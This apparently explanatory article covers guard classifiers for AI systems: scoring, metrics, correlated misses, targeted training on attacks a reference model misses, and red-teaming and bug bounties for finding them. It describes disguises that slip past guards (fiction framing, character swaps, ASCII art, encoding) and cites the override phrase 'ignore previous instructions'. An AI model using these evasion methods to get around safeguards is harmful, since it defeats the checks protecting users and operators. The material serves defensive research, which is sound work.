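# Training guardian models on attacks that general-purpose models miss

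## What a guardian model does and which attacks general-purpose models miss

A guardian model, or guard, is a classifier that checks text entering or leaving an AI system and labels it harmful or harmless. It is separate from the model it protects, usually a chat model, and tends to be small, typically with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to the machine learning newsletter Turing Post. Meta introduced Llama Guard in 2023, and Google, IBM, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Alibaba's Qwen team have since published their own guards. People often use "guardrail" to mean the same thing, but that word also covers fixed rules, keyword filters and other safeguards.

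An attack is an input written to get harmful help past these defences. The best-known kind, the jailbreak, is meant to make a chat model break its own rules. Guards stop many attacks, and the ones they miss tend to be similar. For example, a guard may flag every plain question about breaking into an email account but pass the same question whenever it is written as a scene from a novel. A systematic miss is a class of harmful inputs like this one, with a shared form or topic, that a model repeatedly labels harmless. Because the inputs are similar, developers can collect them and train a guard on them.

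### Where a guard sits and how it decides

A guard can be placed before the protected model, where it reads the user's request and can stop it before the model produces anything. It can also be placed after the model, where it judges the answer in the context of the request. Many systems do both, because a request that looks innocent can draw out a harmful answer, and the model may refuse a request that looks alarming. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes ServiceNow's guard, which looks for manipulation in the user's message and for harm in the assistant's reply.

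Most guards cannot check an answer until the chat model has finished writing it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan et al., 2025) describes a version of the Qwen team's guard that scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as the chat model writes it. It raises a flag only when two tokens in a row look harmful, so that one odd word does not cut off a conversation. In about 86% of 813 answers that people had marked sentence by sentence, the guard's first flag fell in the sentence where the harm began.

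Most current guards are themselves language models, and they receive their task as text. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Granite Guardian*, give the template for IBM's guard. It contains an instruction to act as a safety agent, the message to check, a definition of the risk, and a question that the guard must answer with "Yes" (harmful) or "No". A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The IBM team takes the likeliest tokens, adds up the probabilities of all spellings of "Yes", and does the same for "No". With Y and N for the two sums, the probability of harm is

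p = Y / (Y + N)

If "Yes" has probability 0.55, "yes" 0.07 and "No" 0.33, then p = 0.62 / 0.95, or about 0.65.

The operator needs a threshold to turn that number into a decision. The guard flags this request at a threshold of 0.5 but lets it through at 0.7. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Developers usually choose the threshold using labelled examples kept out of training. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for models that handle both images and text, uses this method. Qwen3Guard offers a coarser control. Its middle label, "controversial", counts as harmful in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

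### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a guard checks 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guard flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags: 45 / 900 = 5%.
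- Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful: 80 / 125 = 64%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either one is low: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71. Some papers write this as 71.

Precision and F1 depend on how common harmful requests are. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful, the same guard would catch 8 of them and flag about 50 harmless ones. Its recall and false positive rate would not change, but precision would fall to about 14% and F1 to about 0.24.

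An average can also hide a systematic miss. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed requests use one disguise, and the guard caught no requests that used it. Its overall recall is still 80%, but its recall is zero on that disguise and 94% (80 out of 85) on everything else.

Published scores can also mislead because the people who label test sets do not agree on what counts as harmful. Zhao and colleagues ran the largest Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, on a public test set called Aegis and got an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test set, loose mode scored higher, with 81.3 against 68.8 in strict mode. The two modes differ only in how they treat the middle label. So when a guard disagrees with a test label, the guard may have missed something, or the labellers may have worked from a different policy.

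### Three kinds of general-purpose model

A general-purpose model is one built for broad use. Three kinds matter here because each can fail to stop an attack.

Chat models have refusals of their own, which they acquire in safety training. How well these hold up depends heavily on the form of the request. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its gpt-oss models has a striking pair of figures for the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. On a standard test of requests for non-violent illicit help, all of the model's answers passed as not unsafe. On conversations closer to real use, with many turns and less direct wording, 69.2% passed in the corresponding category. OpenAI designed the second test to be harder, so some of the fall is by construction, but the kind of harm is much the same. Smaller models do worse. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from a jailbreak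 collection, and a larger Qwen model rated only 47.5% of its answers safe. (WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, rated 64.7% of them safe, which says something about how far such numbers depend on the marker.)

A chat model can also serve as a judge when someone gives it a written policy and a text and asks for a verdict. In OpenAI's internal test, the judge had to apply several policies to each text and scored a point only if it got every one right. gpt-5-thinking, then OpenAI's main reasoning model, scored 43.2%, against 46.3% for the larger of two models that OpenAI had trained for this task. On ToxicChat, a public set of user queries, gpt-5-thinking was slightly ahead, with an F1 of 81.0 against 79.3. A good chat model can therefore judge about as well as a model trained for the task, though both got more than half the items in the internal test wrong. These are 2025 models,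 and newer ones may well do better.

The remaining kind is a guard trained on broad harm categories, such as Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls these guards "prebaked" because their definitions of harm are built in. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, for instance, targets sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, none of which fits a request for forged receipts very well.

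### Three kinds of systematic miss

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how an ordinary safety classifier learns. People label thousands of examples according to a policy, and the classifier trains on them without ever seeing the policy. It has to infer the rule from what the harmful examples have in common and how they differ from the harmless ones, so the rule it learns can include anything the examples happen to share. Chat models and prompted judges learn in other ways, but they too depend on what their training covered. Three kinds of missed attacks follow.

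**Some attacks put a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form**, such as the email question rewritten as a scene from a novel or with digits in place of some letters. The guard's training data contained the harm, but mostly in other forms. The Qwen team's data shows how this can happen. Zhao and colleagues generated harmful prompts about explosives by telling a model to use particular words, such as "bomb". They also paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the guard would not treat "make" as a sign of danger. This is sensible, but it leaves "bomb" as the obvious cue, and an attacker can avoid that word. The team itself lists paraphrase, obfuscation and manipulated context among the guard's weaknesses. ServiceNow addressed the problem directly. By the counts in *AprielGuard*, about 93,000 of its 328,000 training samples are adversarial, and the developers added typing errors,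 swapped symbols and reordered sentences to the data, though these additions cover only the disguises they thought of.

**New harm in ordinary wording.** A user might ask where to buy a newly banned stimulant, using a brand name that its sellers coined after the guard's training data ended. The question reads like one about an energy drink. It can pass without any rewording because the guard lacks the fact that connects the name with harm. Turing Post notes the same limit for Llama Guard 4, which may struggle with categories that require factual or up-to-date knowledge.

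**Harm that depends on local language or context.** A word that means a vegetable in the dictionary may be an insult in one district, and a guard trained elsewhere will classify it as harmless. Some of these failures occur because the guard handles the language poorly. On a multilingual test of harmful prompts, Zhao and colleagues measured an F1 of 93.9 for WildGuard in English and 17.3 in Arabic. But a guard can handle a language and still miss harm that depends on local context. WildGuard scored 82.0 on a general safety test translated into Chinese and 17.8 on a set of politically sensitive Chinese prompts. The other outside guards scored between 5.7 and 48.3 on that set, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 88.6.

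That last gap is somewhat suspect because the Qwen team wrote the political test set itself and trained its own guard to flag political falsehoods as a separate category. The other guards' scores therefore partly reflect a different idea of what is harmful. Still, the contrast within WildGuard's own results is hard to explain by language alone. Training data is a likely reason. Chinese and English make up almost half of Qwen3Guard's data, and the team used machine translation to extend it to 15 more languages. Translating English insults into Thai does not add the insults that exist only in Thai, and Zhao and colleagues concede that their guard may overlook regional laws, norms and sensitivities.

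A single attack can combine all three, for example a new local scam that someone describes in slang and disguises as a joke.

### The guards in use in 2026

Four guards come up repeatedly in current work, and they differ mainly in what they return.

| Guard | Current version | Parameters | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 4.1, April 2026 | 8 billion | Yes or no for a chosen criterion, with or without reasoning |
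| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 2025 release | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion | Safe, controversial or unsafe, plus a harm category |
| AprielGuard (ServiceNow) | 2025 release | 8 billion | Separate labels for harm and for manipulation, with optional reasoning |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | October 2025 preview | 20 and 120 billion | A verdict under a policy that the user supplies, plus reasoning |

The newest version is not always the best at catching harm. Ollama, a service for running open models, lists an F1 of 0.79 on unfamiliar safety tests for Granite Guardian 4.1, against 0.81 for version 3.3. Version 4.1 improved mainly at following custom instructions and spotting faulty calls to outside tools. IBM trained and tested the model only on English, according to its documentation, whose code examples still use version 3.3. ServiceNow claims that AprielGuard gets better results than Granite Guardian,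 but compared it with version 3.3 and earlier. The two remaining guards are older but still in use. *PGuard* uses Qwen3Guard as a baseline, and in March 2026 OpenAI published a set of policies for gpt-oss-safeguard in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

More training data has not eliminated missed attacks. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists 10,500 training samples for ShieldGemma and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard, but Qwen3Guard's developers still warn about reworded attacks.

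gpt-oss-safeguard is the most serious alternative to training a guard on its misses. Its users write down a new rule and the model applies it at once, with no new examples and no retraining, which ought to help most with new harm in ordinary wording. OpenAI is frank about the limits. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat it, and it is slow and expensive to run on everything. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning of this sort took up to 16% of all computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the text that they pick out to the reasoning model. An attack that the small classifier misses never reaches the larger one.

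## How training on missed attacks differs from general safety fine-tuning

In general safety fine-tuning, the developer trains an existing model further on a large, broad mixture of harmful and harmless cases. The aim is to make a chat model refuse more reliably or a guard classify better. Targeted training changes only the guard. The developer picks a general-purpose model as the reference model, finds inputs that the reference model gets wrong, and concentrates the guard's training data on them.

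### The two objectives

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. For general training of a guard, that number is

L_general(θ) = E_P[ ℓ(g_θ(x), y) ]

Here x is a text and y is its correct label, harmful or harmless. The guard g, with parameters θ, estimates the probability that x is harmful. The loss on one example, ℓ, decreases as the guard gives the correct label a higher probability. P is the distribution of training cases, in practice a large mixed dataset, and E_P is the average over it. The same formula describes safety fine-tuning of a chat model if g stands for the chat model and y for the answer the developer wants, such as a refusal.

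Targeted training adds a term:

L_targeted(θ) = E_P[ ℓ(g_θ(x), y) ] + λ · E_Q[ ℓ(g_θ(x), y) ]

Q is the distribution of inputs on which the reference model f is wrong (f(x) ≠ y), which includes false alarms as well as misses. The developer chooses the weight λ. When λ is zero, the formula reduces to general training, and a larger λ gives f's errors more weight. The reference model is not trained and only determines which inputs belong to Q. A developer who keeps only the misses also needs paired harmless examples, because without them the guard could do well on Q by flagging everything that resembles an attack.

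The extra term has a precedent in work on classifiers that do well on average but badly on some groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a method in which the developer trains a first model, collects the training examples it gets wrong (the error set), and trains a final model on data that contains each of those examples λ times and every other example once. *Data-IQ* (2022) writes this objective as λ times the loss on the error set plus the loss on everything else. The errors in that method come from an earlier model trained on the same data, whereas a guard's developer uses the errors of f, which may be a quite different model, and can look for them outside the original training data.

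### How an average hides a rare pattern

An illustrative training set has 100,000 examples, of which 200 are attacks that follow a missed pattern, such as harmful questions rewritten as scenes from a novel. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the guard gives to the correct label. In this example, the loss is 2.0 on each of the 200 attacks (p is about 14%) and 0.05 on every other example (p is about 95%). The developer then adds 2,000 new attacks of the same pattern and 2,000 paired harmless examples.

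| | Loss before | Loss after the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of the missed pattern | 200 × 2.0 = 400 | 2,200 × 2.0 = 4,400 |
| Paired harmless examples | none | 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 |
| All other examples | 99,800 × 0.05 = 4,990 | 4,990 |
| Total | 5,390 | 9,490 |
| Share from the missed pattern | 7% | 46% |

Before the addition, mastering the pattern would lower the average loss from 0.054 to 0.050. Cutting the loss on the other 99,800 examples by 8% would have the same effect, so a developer who watches only the average could not tell which had happened. After the addition, nearly half of the total loss comes from the pattern.

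These shares somewhat overstate the pattern's influence, because training follows the slope of the loss. With cross-entropy, an example pushes the guard's score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.86 for a missed attack and 0.05 for an example that the guard already handles. By that measure, 4,000 examples in a set of 104,000 still raise the pattern's share substantially, from about 3% to about 28%.

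The developer could also count each of the original 200 attacks eleven times. The loss would again be 4,400, without any new data. But a guard that sees the same few examples repeatedly may memorise them. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that accuracy on the worst-served group falls sharply when image and text classifiers are trained for a long time with heavy repetition or weighting. The paper suggests that the classifiers overfit to a small group whose members come up far more often than the rest.

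The best weighting method also varies between classifiers. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five classifiers on data in which under 4% of the cases were harmful, and compared six ways of handling the imbalance. Using a selection rule that put recall first, they chose a weighted loss for Llama Guard, repetition of harmful cases for two other classifiers, focal loss (which gives less weight to cases the classifier already handles well) for a fourth, and plain, unweighted training for the fifth.

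Wrong labels are another problem, because some examples are in an error set only because they were mislabelled. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) warns that upweighting the whole error set amplifies these examples along with the useful ones, and proposes removing outliers before the second round of training. The risk is considerable for guards. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares seven safety judges on the same chat model answers and reports a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). The judges differed systematically, so changing the judge would change which inputs count as f's errors. That project kept only answers that all seven judges called safe or at least five called harmful. This gives cleaner labels but discards the disputed cases, which probably include some of the interesting misses.

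### What a guard adds to the model beside it

A guard seldom works alone. An attack has to get past both the guard and f, whether f is the protected chat model with its own refusals or another guard. The share of attacks that gets through is

P(both miss) = P(f misses) × P(guard misses, given that f misses)

If f misses 10% of attacks and the guard misses 80% of those, 8% of all attacks remain uncaught. If the guard misses only 20% of those, 2% remain. The guard's performance on the other 90% makes no difference to this figure because f already stops them. Suppose two guards face the same 1,000 attacks, of which f misses 100:

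| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among the 900 attacks that f stops | 10 | 180 |
| Misses among the 100 attacks that f misses | 80 | 20 |
| Miss rate when tested alone | 9% | 20% |
| Attacks that get past both | 8% | 2% |

Guard A looks more than twice as good as Guard B on an ordinary test, but when each is used alongside f, Guard A leaves four times as many attacks uncaught. The useful measure here is recall on the attacks f misses, which is 20% for Guard A and 80% for Guard B.

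Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the joint miss rate in terms of a correlation:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

The two miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. When ρ is zero, the misses are independent, and the probability that both models miss an attack is p₁p₂. In the example above, ρ is about 0.83 for Guard A and zero for Guard B. Guard B comes out ahead without any special skill on f's misses because its own misses are independent of f's. Targeted training aims to reduce the overlap further. A guard with the same 20% miss rate and no misses in common with f would have a ρ of about −0.17, and no attack would get past both.

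A second safety check helps less when it misses the same actions as the first. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safety checks on 560 actions that an AI agent should not carry out, such as deleting a production database. Two chat models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, so each judge missed about half of what the other missed. A set of fixed text-matching rules did slightly worse alone, missing 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one judge.

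Yang also found that an extra set of rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by 20% but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through, which is a problem for anyone who ranks guards by their individual scores. The tests used a fixed collection of actions, with no attacker trying to beat both layers at once, so the small joint miss rates would probably be higher for a system under attack.

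Adding a guard reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, because a harmless request fails if either layer blocks it. A guard that catches every attack that f misses can therefore still make the system unusable. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards into one system and measured a false refusal rate of 83%, compared with the 60% they had expected from testing each safeguard separately.

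### How far language models share their errors

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, although the usual reason for adding a second model is the assumption that they fail differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested this assumption on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) used a measure that corrects for accuracy and also found that models' mistakes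 become more alike as the models become more capable.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, fewer than the best single model, which got 90.5%. A developer who pools several general-purpose judges to cover each other's misses should expect similarly poor results.

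These percentages do not apply directly to guards, because when the only labels are harmful and harmless, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The relevant measure for guards is how often both models are wrong on the same input, and Yang's figures are closer to that. Those figures also show no clear advantage from taking the second judge from another company.

Mishra and colleagues, by contrast, found that most prompts that drew harmful answers did so from some models but not others. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven chat models from three families, and 509 drew a harmful answer from at least one model. Of these, 159 worked on exactly one model and only 18 worked on all seven. Still, 18 is far more than the near-zero number expected if the models failed independently at their measured rates. Models in the same family also shared some failures, including 43 prompts on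 which all three Gemma models failed and no other model did.

Some of the overlap arises because certain requests are harder than others for any model to handle. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each of their seven safeguards separately and recorded which harmful requests got through. Excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything, the average correlation between safeguards was 0.585, but it fell to 0.171 once they accounted for how easily each request succeeded with no safeguard. An attacker could reword these requests for each safeguard, so the correlations don't measure shared misses on identical text. They still suggest a limit for targeted training. Part of Q will consist of inputs that f misses because they are hard for any model, and applying the same recipe to a different model will not make them easy.

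How the two models differ seems to matter more than who made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used file compression to compare 38 models by how much structure their texts share. Shared failure, corrected for chance, was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. The association is modest after accounting for capability and meaning, and it was measured on ordinary benchmarks. This is some reason to build the guard on a base model unlike f, but a different base model will not remove the overlap in failures by itself.

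Targeted training also works only if f's errors follow patterns that a second model can learn. *CorrectGuard* (2026) offers some evidence that they do. It trained separate models to predict whether a guard's decision was right and tested them on a kind of data absent from their training. The more successful approach was 25.8 percentage points more accurate than trusting every decision when paired with a fairly weak Granite Guardian, and 13.6 points more accurate with a stronger GPT-OSS guard. A better reference model leaves fewer errors to correct, and those errors may also be less regular.

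### GuardSet, a broad training set

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of broad guard training. Its dataset, GuardSet, combines about 208,000 queries from more than 55 public datasets. The team mapped the existing labels onto its own scheme and had a language model write an explanation for each query. A second model then filtered out explanations that did not fit, and people checked samples.

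The training part contains about 103,700 harmful and 96,600 harmless queries. Most of the harmless ones are exam questions, mathematics, trivia and general instructions. The harmful ones include about 52,800 jailbreaks, of which 50,000 come from a single collection, WildJailbreak, and 78 from a collection of ChatGPT jailbreak prompts. A particular disguise can therefore have very little weight in the mixture, even though it combines 55 datasets.

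The resulting guard, GuardAdvisor, has an unusual job. It does not block a suspicious query but attaches a warning to it and lets the chat model answer with the warning in view. The first stage of its training is the general objective almost to the letter: the team averages the loss over all examples with equal weight, and the loss covers the explanation as well as the label. In a second stage the guard produces several outputs for each query, and a judge model rewards those with the correct label and a consistent explanation. The team tried different data for this stage:

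| Training of GuardAdvisor | Harmless queries correct | Harmful queries correct |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 69.0% | 97.8% |
| Second stage with one dataset new to the guard | 75.2% | 96.0% |
| Second stage with seven new datasets | 87.5% | 84.3% |
| The same with balanced categories | 95.1% | 86.0% |

After the first stage, the guard caught nearly all harmful queries but wrongly flagged almost a third of the harmless ones. Training on varied data fixed the false flags but raised the error rate on harmful queries from about 2% to 14%. Average accuracy still improved from 83.4% to 90.5%, a success by the general objective. As Huang and colleagues increased the amount of first-stage data, accuracy on harmful queries rose, accuracy on harmless ones fell, and the average hardly changed.

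GuardAdvisor averages 90.5%, about the same as WildGuard (90.4%) and an older Granite Guardian (90.6%), though it has the harder task of explaining its labels. A model with any of these averages could still consistently miss one kind of attack. GuardAdvisor gets about 430 of the 3,063 harmful test queries wrong, and if 300 of those were disguised in the same way, training on a few thousand well-chosen examples might help more than training on another 100,000 general ones.

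### The two approaches point by point

Practitioners' access to a chat model often determines whether they can safety-train it or must rely on a guard, before they compare results. *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024) points out that most practitioners lack the resources and access to safety-train a chat model, since they reach it only through an API. They can still put a guard in front of it. The table separates general training of a chat model from general training of a guard because the two require very different resources.

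| | General training of the chat model | General training of a guard | Targeted training of a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The chat model's parameters | A separate classifier | A separate classifier |
| Data source | Broad requests with good answers | Broad labelled texts, often public | Inputs that f gets wrong, paired harmless examples and some broad data |
| Labels | A suitable answer for each request | Harmful or harmless, often taken from existing datasets | Harmful or harmless, checked independently of f |
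| Cost of an update | High, with retesting of everything the model does | Moderate | Low for training, high for each example found and checked |
| Transfer to other protected models | None without training each one | The guard works with any of them | The guard works with any of them, but helps most where they share f's misses |
| Typical failure | Refuses harmless requests or gives way to unfamiliar wording | Misses rare patterns | Over-blocking, forgetting, and attacks nobody has found yet |

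Labels need particular care in targeted training. If a developer uses a strong chat model to label the candidate attacks and that model resembles f, it will label many of f's misses as harmless, and they will never enter Q. Goel and colleagues give an example of how similarity distorts judgement. A large Qwen model, acting as judge, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). They also found that a model gains more from training on another model's labels when the two differ. Both findings are reasons to get labels from people, or at least from an unrelated model.

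Training a small classifier on a few thousand new examples takes little compute, and TWGuard, a guard for Taiwanese usage, relies on a small dataset. Most of the work in an update is finding real misses and having someone who understands them check the labels. Broad public datasets are already labeled, though the labels may be poor.

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a guard with 8 billion parameters blocked the same 96% to 98% of attacks in front of two different chat models, because its labels depend only on the prompt. But a guard trained on the attacks that one chat model misses may be less useful if the operator replaces that model. The new model will miss different attacks, as Mishra and colleagues' seven models did, so the developer has to collect missed attacks again. General safety fine-tuning does not depend on the chat model in this way.

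Training on narrow data causes its own problems. Rawat and colleagues note that many examples in one attack dataset start with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so a classifier may learn little beyond those phrases. They also warn that a guard that is highly sensitive to anything resembling an attack, including harmless role-play, produces many refusals. However, they consider a single guard for all adversarial prompts "far-fetched", and recommend tailoring guards to the threats each application faces.

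### What only broad data can supply

The case for broad training data is strong, and targeted training depends on such data because Q contains only the misses that somebody has found. A developer cannot give extra weight to a disguise they have never seen, but a broad dataset may include something similar by chance. Even DARWIN-Guard, which trains a guard against an attacker that keeps adapting, can learn only from the attacks this attacker finds.

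In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a specialized filter that flags improbable text stopped every attack of one type and none of another. A broadly trained guard stopped at least 96% of the attacks in each of the three types tested. Judged by recall on the attacks the filter missed, the guard would complement the filter very well, even though nobody had trained it on those misses.

A guard that fails on different inputs from its partner also adds little if it misses too many attacks. Yang's rules shared few misses with the judges overall, but they missed 52.9% of actions from an unfamiliar field, mostly cloud computing and software infrastructure. Such a layer lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently. A guard trained only on a few thousand disguised attacks would have a similar weakness. It must learn to recognise an ordinary request for explosives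 before it can recognise one inside a story, and the examples that teach this are in P.

This is why E_P stays in the targeted objective. If λ is so large that the first term has little effect, the guard may lose its earlier competence while its score on Q improves. If λ is close to zero, the missed pattern again makes up only a few percent of the loss. The formula doesn't determine the right value, so the developer has to find it by testing separately on f's misses and on ordinary traffic.

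## Finding the attacks that general-purpose models miss

Targeted training needs inputs that the reference model f gets wrong. Before collecting them, a developer should check that enough exist to justify a separate guard, because a chat model with a one-line instruction may already catch most attacks.

### Checking that there is a gap

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised products with six general chat models. Its test, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, plus more than 5,000 disguised versions. Of the disguised harmful prompts, 3,557 use stories or role-play templates, 548 alter the text, for example by encoding or reversing it, and 60 come from a model that keeps rewording a request until it works. The chat models were simply told to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for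 a benign one.

With D and P for recall on disguised and plain harmful prompts, and FPR for the false positive rate on plain harmless ones, the BELLS score is

score = D/4 + P/4 + (1 − FPR)/2

| System | Recall, disguised | Recall, plain | False positive rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
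| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper's main table appears to have its two recall headings swapped. The order here follows its breakdown by harm category.)

All six chat models scored higher than all five products, though Mistral Large, the lowest-scoring chat model at 0.825, only narrowly beat NeMo, the best product. NeMo is an older chat model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. The score makes some products look better than they are. A system that never flags anything would get 0.5, and LLM Guard gets 0.700 by recognising jailbreak wording while letting through nearly every plain harmful question. BELLS leaves disguised harmless prompts out of the score, so a product isn't penalised for flagging them because of their wording.

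The study has other limits. GPT-4 did the first round of labelling and then scored highest, which Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge as a possible bias. The prompts are single messages, and the team ran the tests in January and February 2025 on models that are now old. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are jailbreak detectors, so their failure on plain questions is weaker evidence against them than it looks.

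Two further results matter for choosing f. Chat models often answered prompts that they classified as harmful when asked for a verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers and verdicts conflicted on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. A model therefore misses different prompts as a judge than as a chat model, and the developer has to decide whether f is the judge or the chat model. The prompted chat models were also weak on expert advice, where they flagged between 3% and 30% of the harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 47%.

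Readers of *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a forum post that presents the same study, objected mainly to the cost of monitoring. One pointed out that having a model check its own traffic roughly doubles the computing bill. The team replied that a cheaper model could monitor a more expensive one for perhaps 10% extra, but it had not tried this. It also suggested using faster hardware to reduce delay. The same reader thought the harmless prompts were too easy to reveal over-blocking (one prompt asks whether the model has heard of the word "schadenfreude").

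Another reader cared only about recall on very harmful questions that the chat model answers, at a very low false positive rate on real traffic. This is close to recall on f's misses, and LLM Guard looks less weak by that measure. A filter that only recognises jailbreak wording can be useful beside a chat model that refuses plainly worded harmful questions, at least against unsophisticated attackers. The team also had some evidence that the chat models make different errors. A vote among three of them raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%, but on a set of only 100 prompts.

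A larger comparison, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems and reversed part of the original result. On plain harmful requests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 94.9% with no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts. The best chat model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5%, which is not a statistically significant difference, and the specialised systems were typically about five times faster. Chat models still did better on jailbreaks. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and wrongly flagged 15.9% of harmless prompts, while Lakera Guard caught 95.3% but wrongly flagged 81.9%. On prompt injection, where a text tries to override the operator's instructions, a small detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% and no chat model exceeded 69.2%, although the chat models were asked only about harm, not injection.

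Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised system only on its main task, so their jailbreak test compared the chat models with just five dedicated detectors. They didn't test broad guards such as Qwen3Guard or Granite Guardian on the disguised prompts, so the result doesn't show whether a good broad guard would beat GPT-5.2 on them.

The breakdowns are more useful to a developer than the rankings. When judging plain requests, GPT-5.2 caught at least 82% in nine of the eleven harm categories but only 67% for self-harm and 64% for hate speech, where Qwen3Guard caught 91% and 85%. Gaps like these are worth looking for, but they may disappear with a different instruction. A longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. Trying two or three instructions takes much less work than training a guard, so it should come first.

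### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A team takes harmful requests that f flags in plain form, disguises each one using many techniques, and keeps the versions that f fails to flag. Because f flagged the original request, the disguise is the likely cause of any miss.

Waibl and colleagues built their jailbreak test in a similar way, though without first checking the plain requests against any one model. They applied 13 techniques to 620 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, which gave 6,406 prompts. The disguised harmless requests show whether a detector reacts to the harm or to the disguise. The median system caught only 11.6% of harmful requests drawn as ASCII art, in large letters made of ordinary characters. Seventeen of the 19 systems caught less than half of these, and the other two also flagged most of the harmless prompts drawn the same way.

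A team can also combine techniques. The same study used a tool called BET, which rewrites a request using 148 building blocks, applied singly, in pairs and in larger combinations, 843 in all.

Red-teaming covers only the harms and techniques that the team thinks of or can generate. Waibl and colleagues left out attacks that an algorithm optimises against one model, because those attacks are specific to that model. A developer whose f is fixed might want to include them.

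If a model from the same family as f writes the attacks, f may recognise their style and appear to miss fewer than it does. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model scored a suspiciously high 97% on synthetic prompts that another Mistral model had written. After a model from outside the test reworded the prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

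### Bug-bounty reports

Another way to find these attacks is to pay outsiders for them. Mozilla's 0DIN runs a bounty programme in which security researchers submit jailbreaks that work against commercial chat models. In *SusFactor*, Silverstein, Golub and colleagues describe a 560-million-parameter classifier trained partly on these reports. They dropped very short texts and exact duplicates, labelled the remaining reports as malicious, and mixed 3,426 of them into a training set of 68,935 examples. Then they trained the same model again without the reports.

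| | With the reports | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (338 attacks) | 12.1% | 77.5% |
| False positive rate (100 harmless prompts) | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Chance that an attack scores above a harmless prompt | 95.4% | 73.3% |

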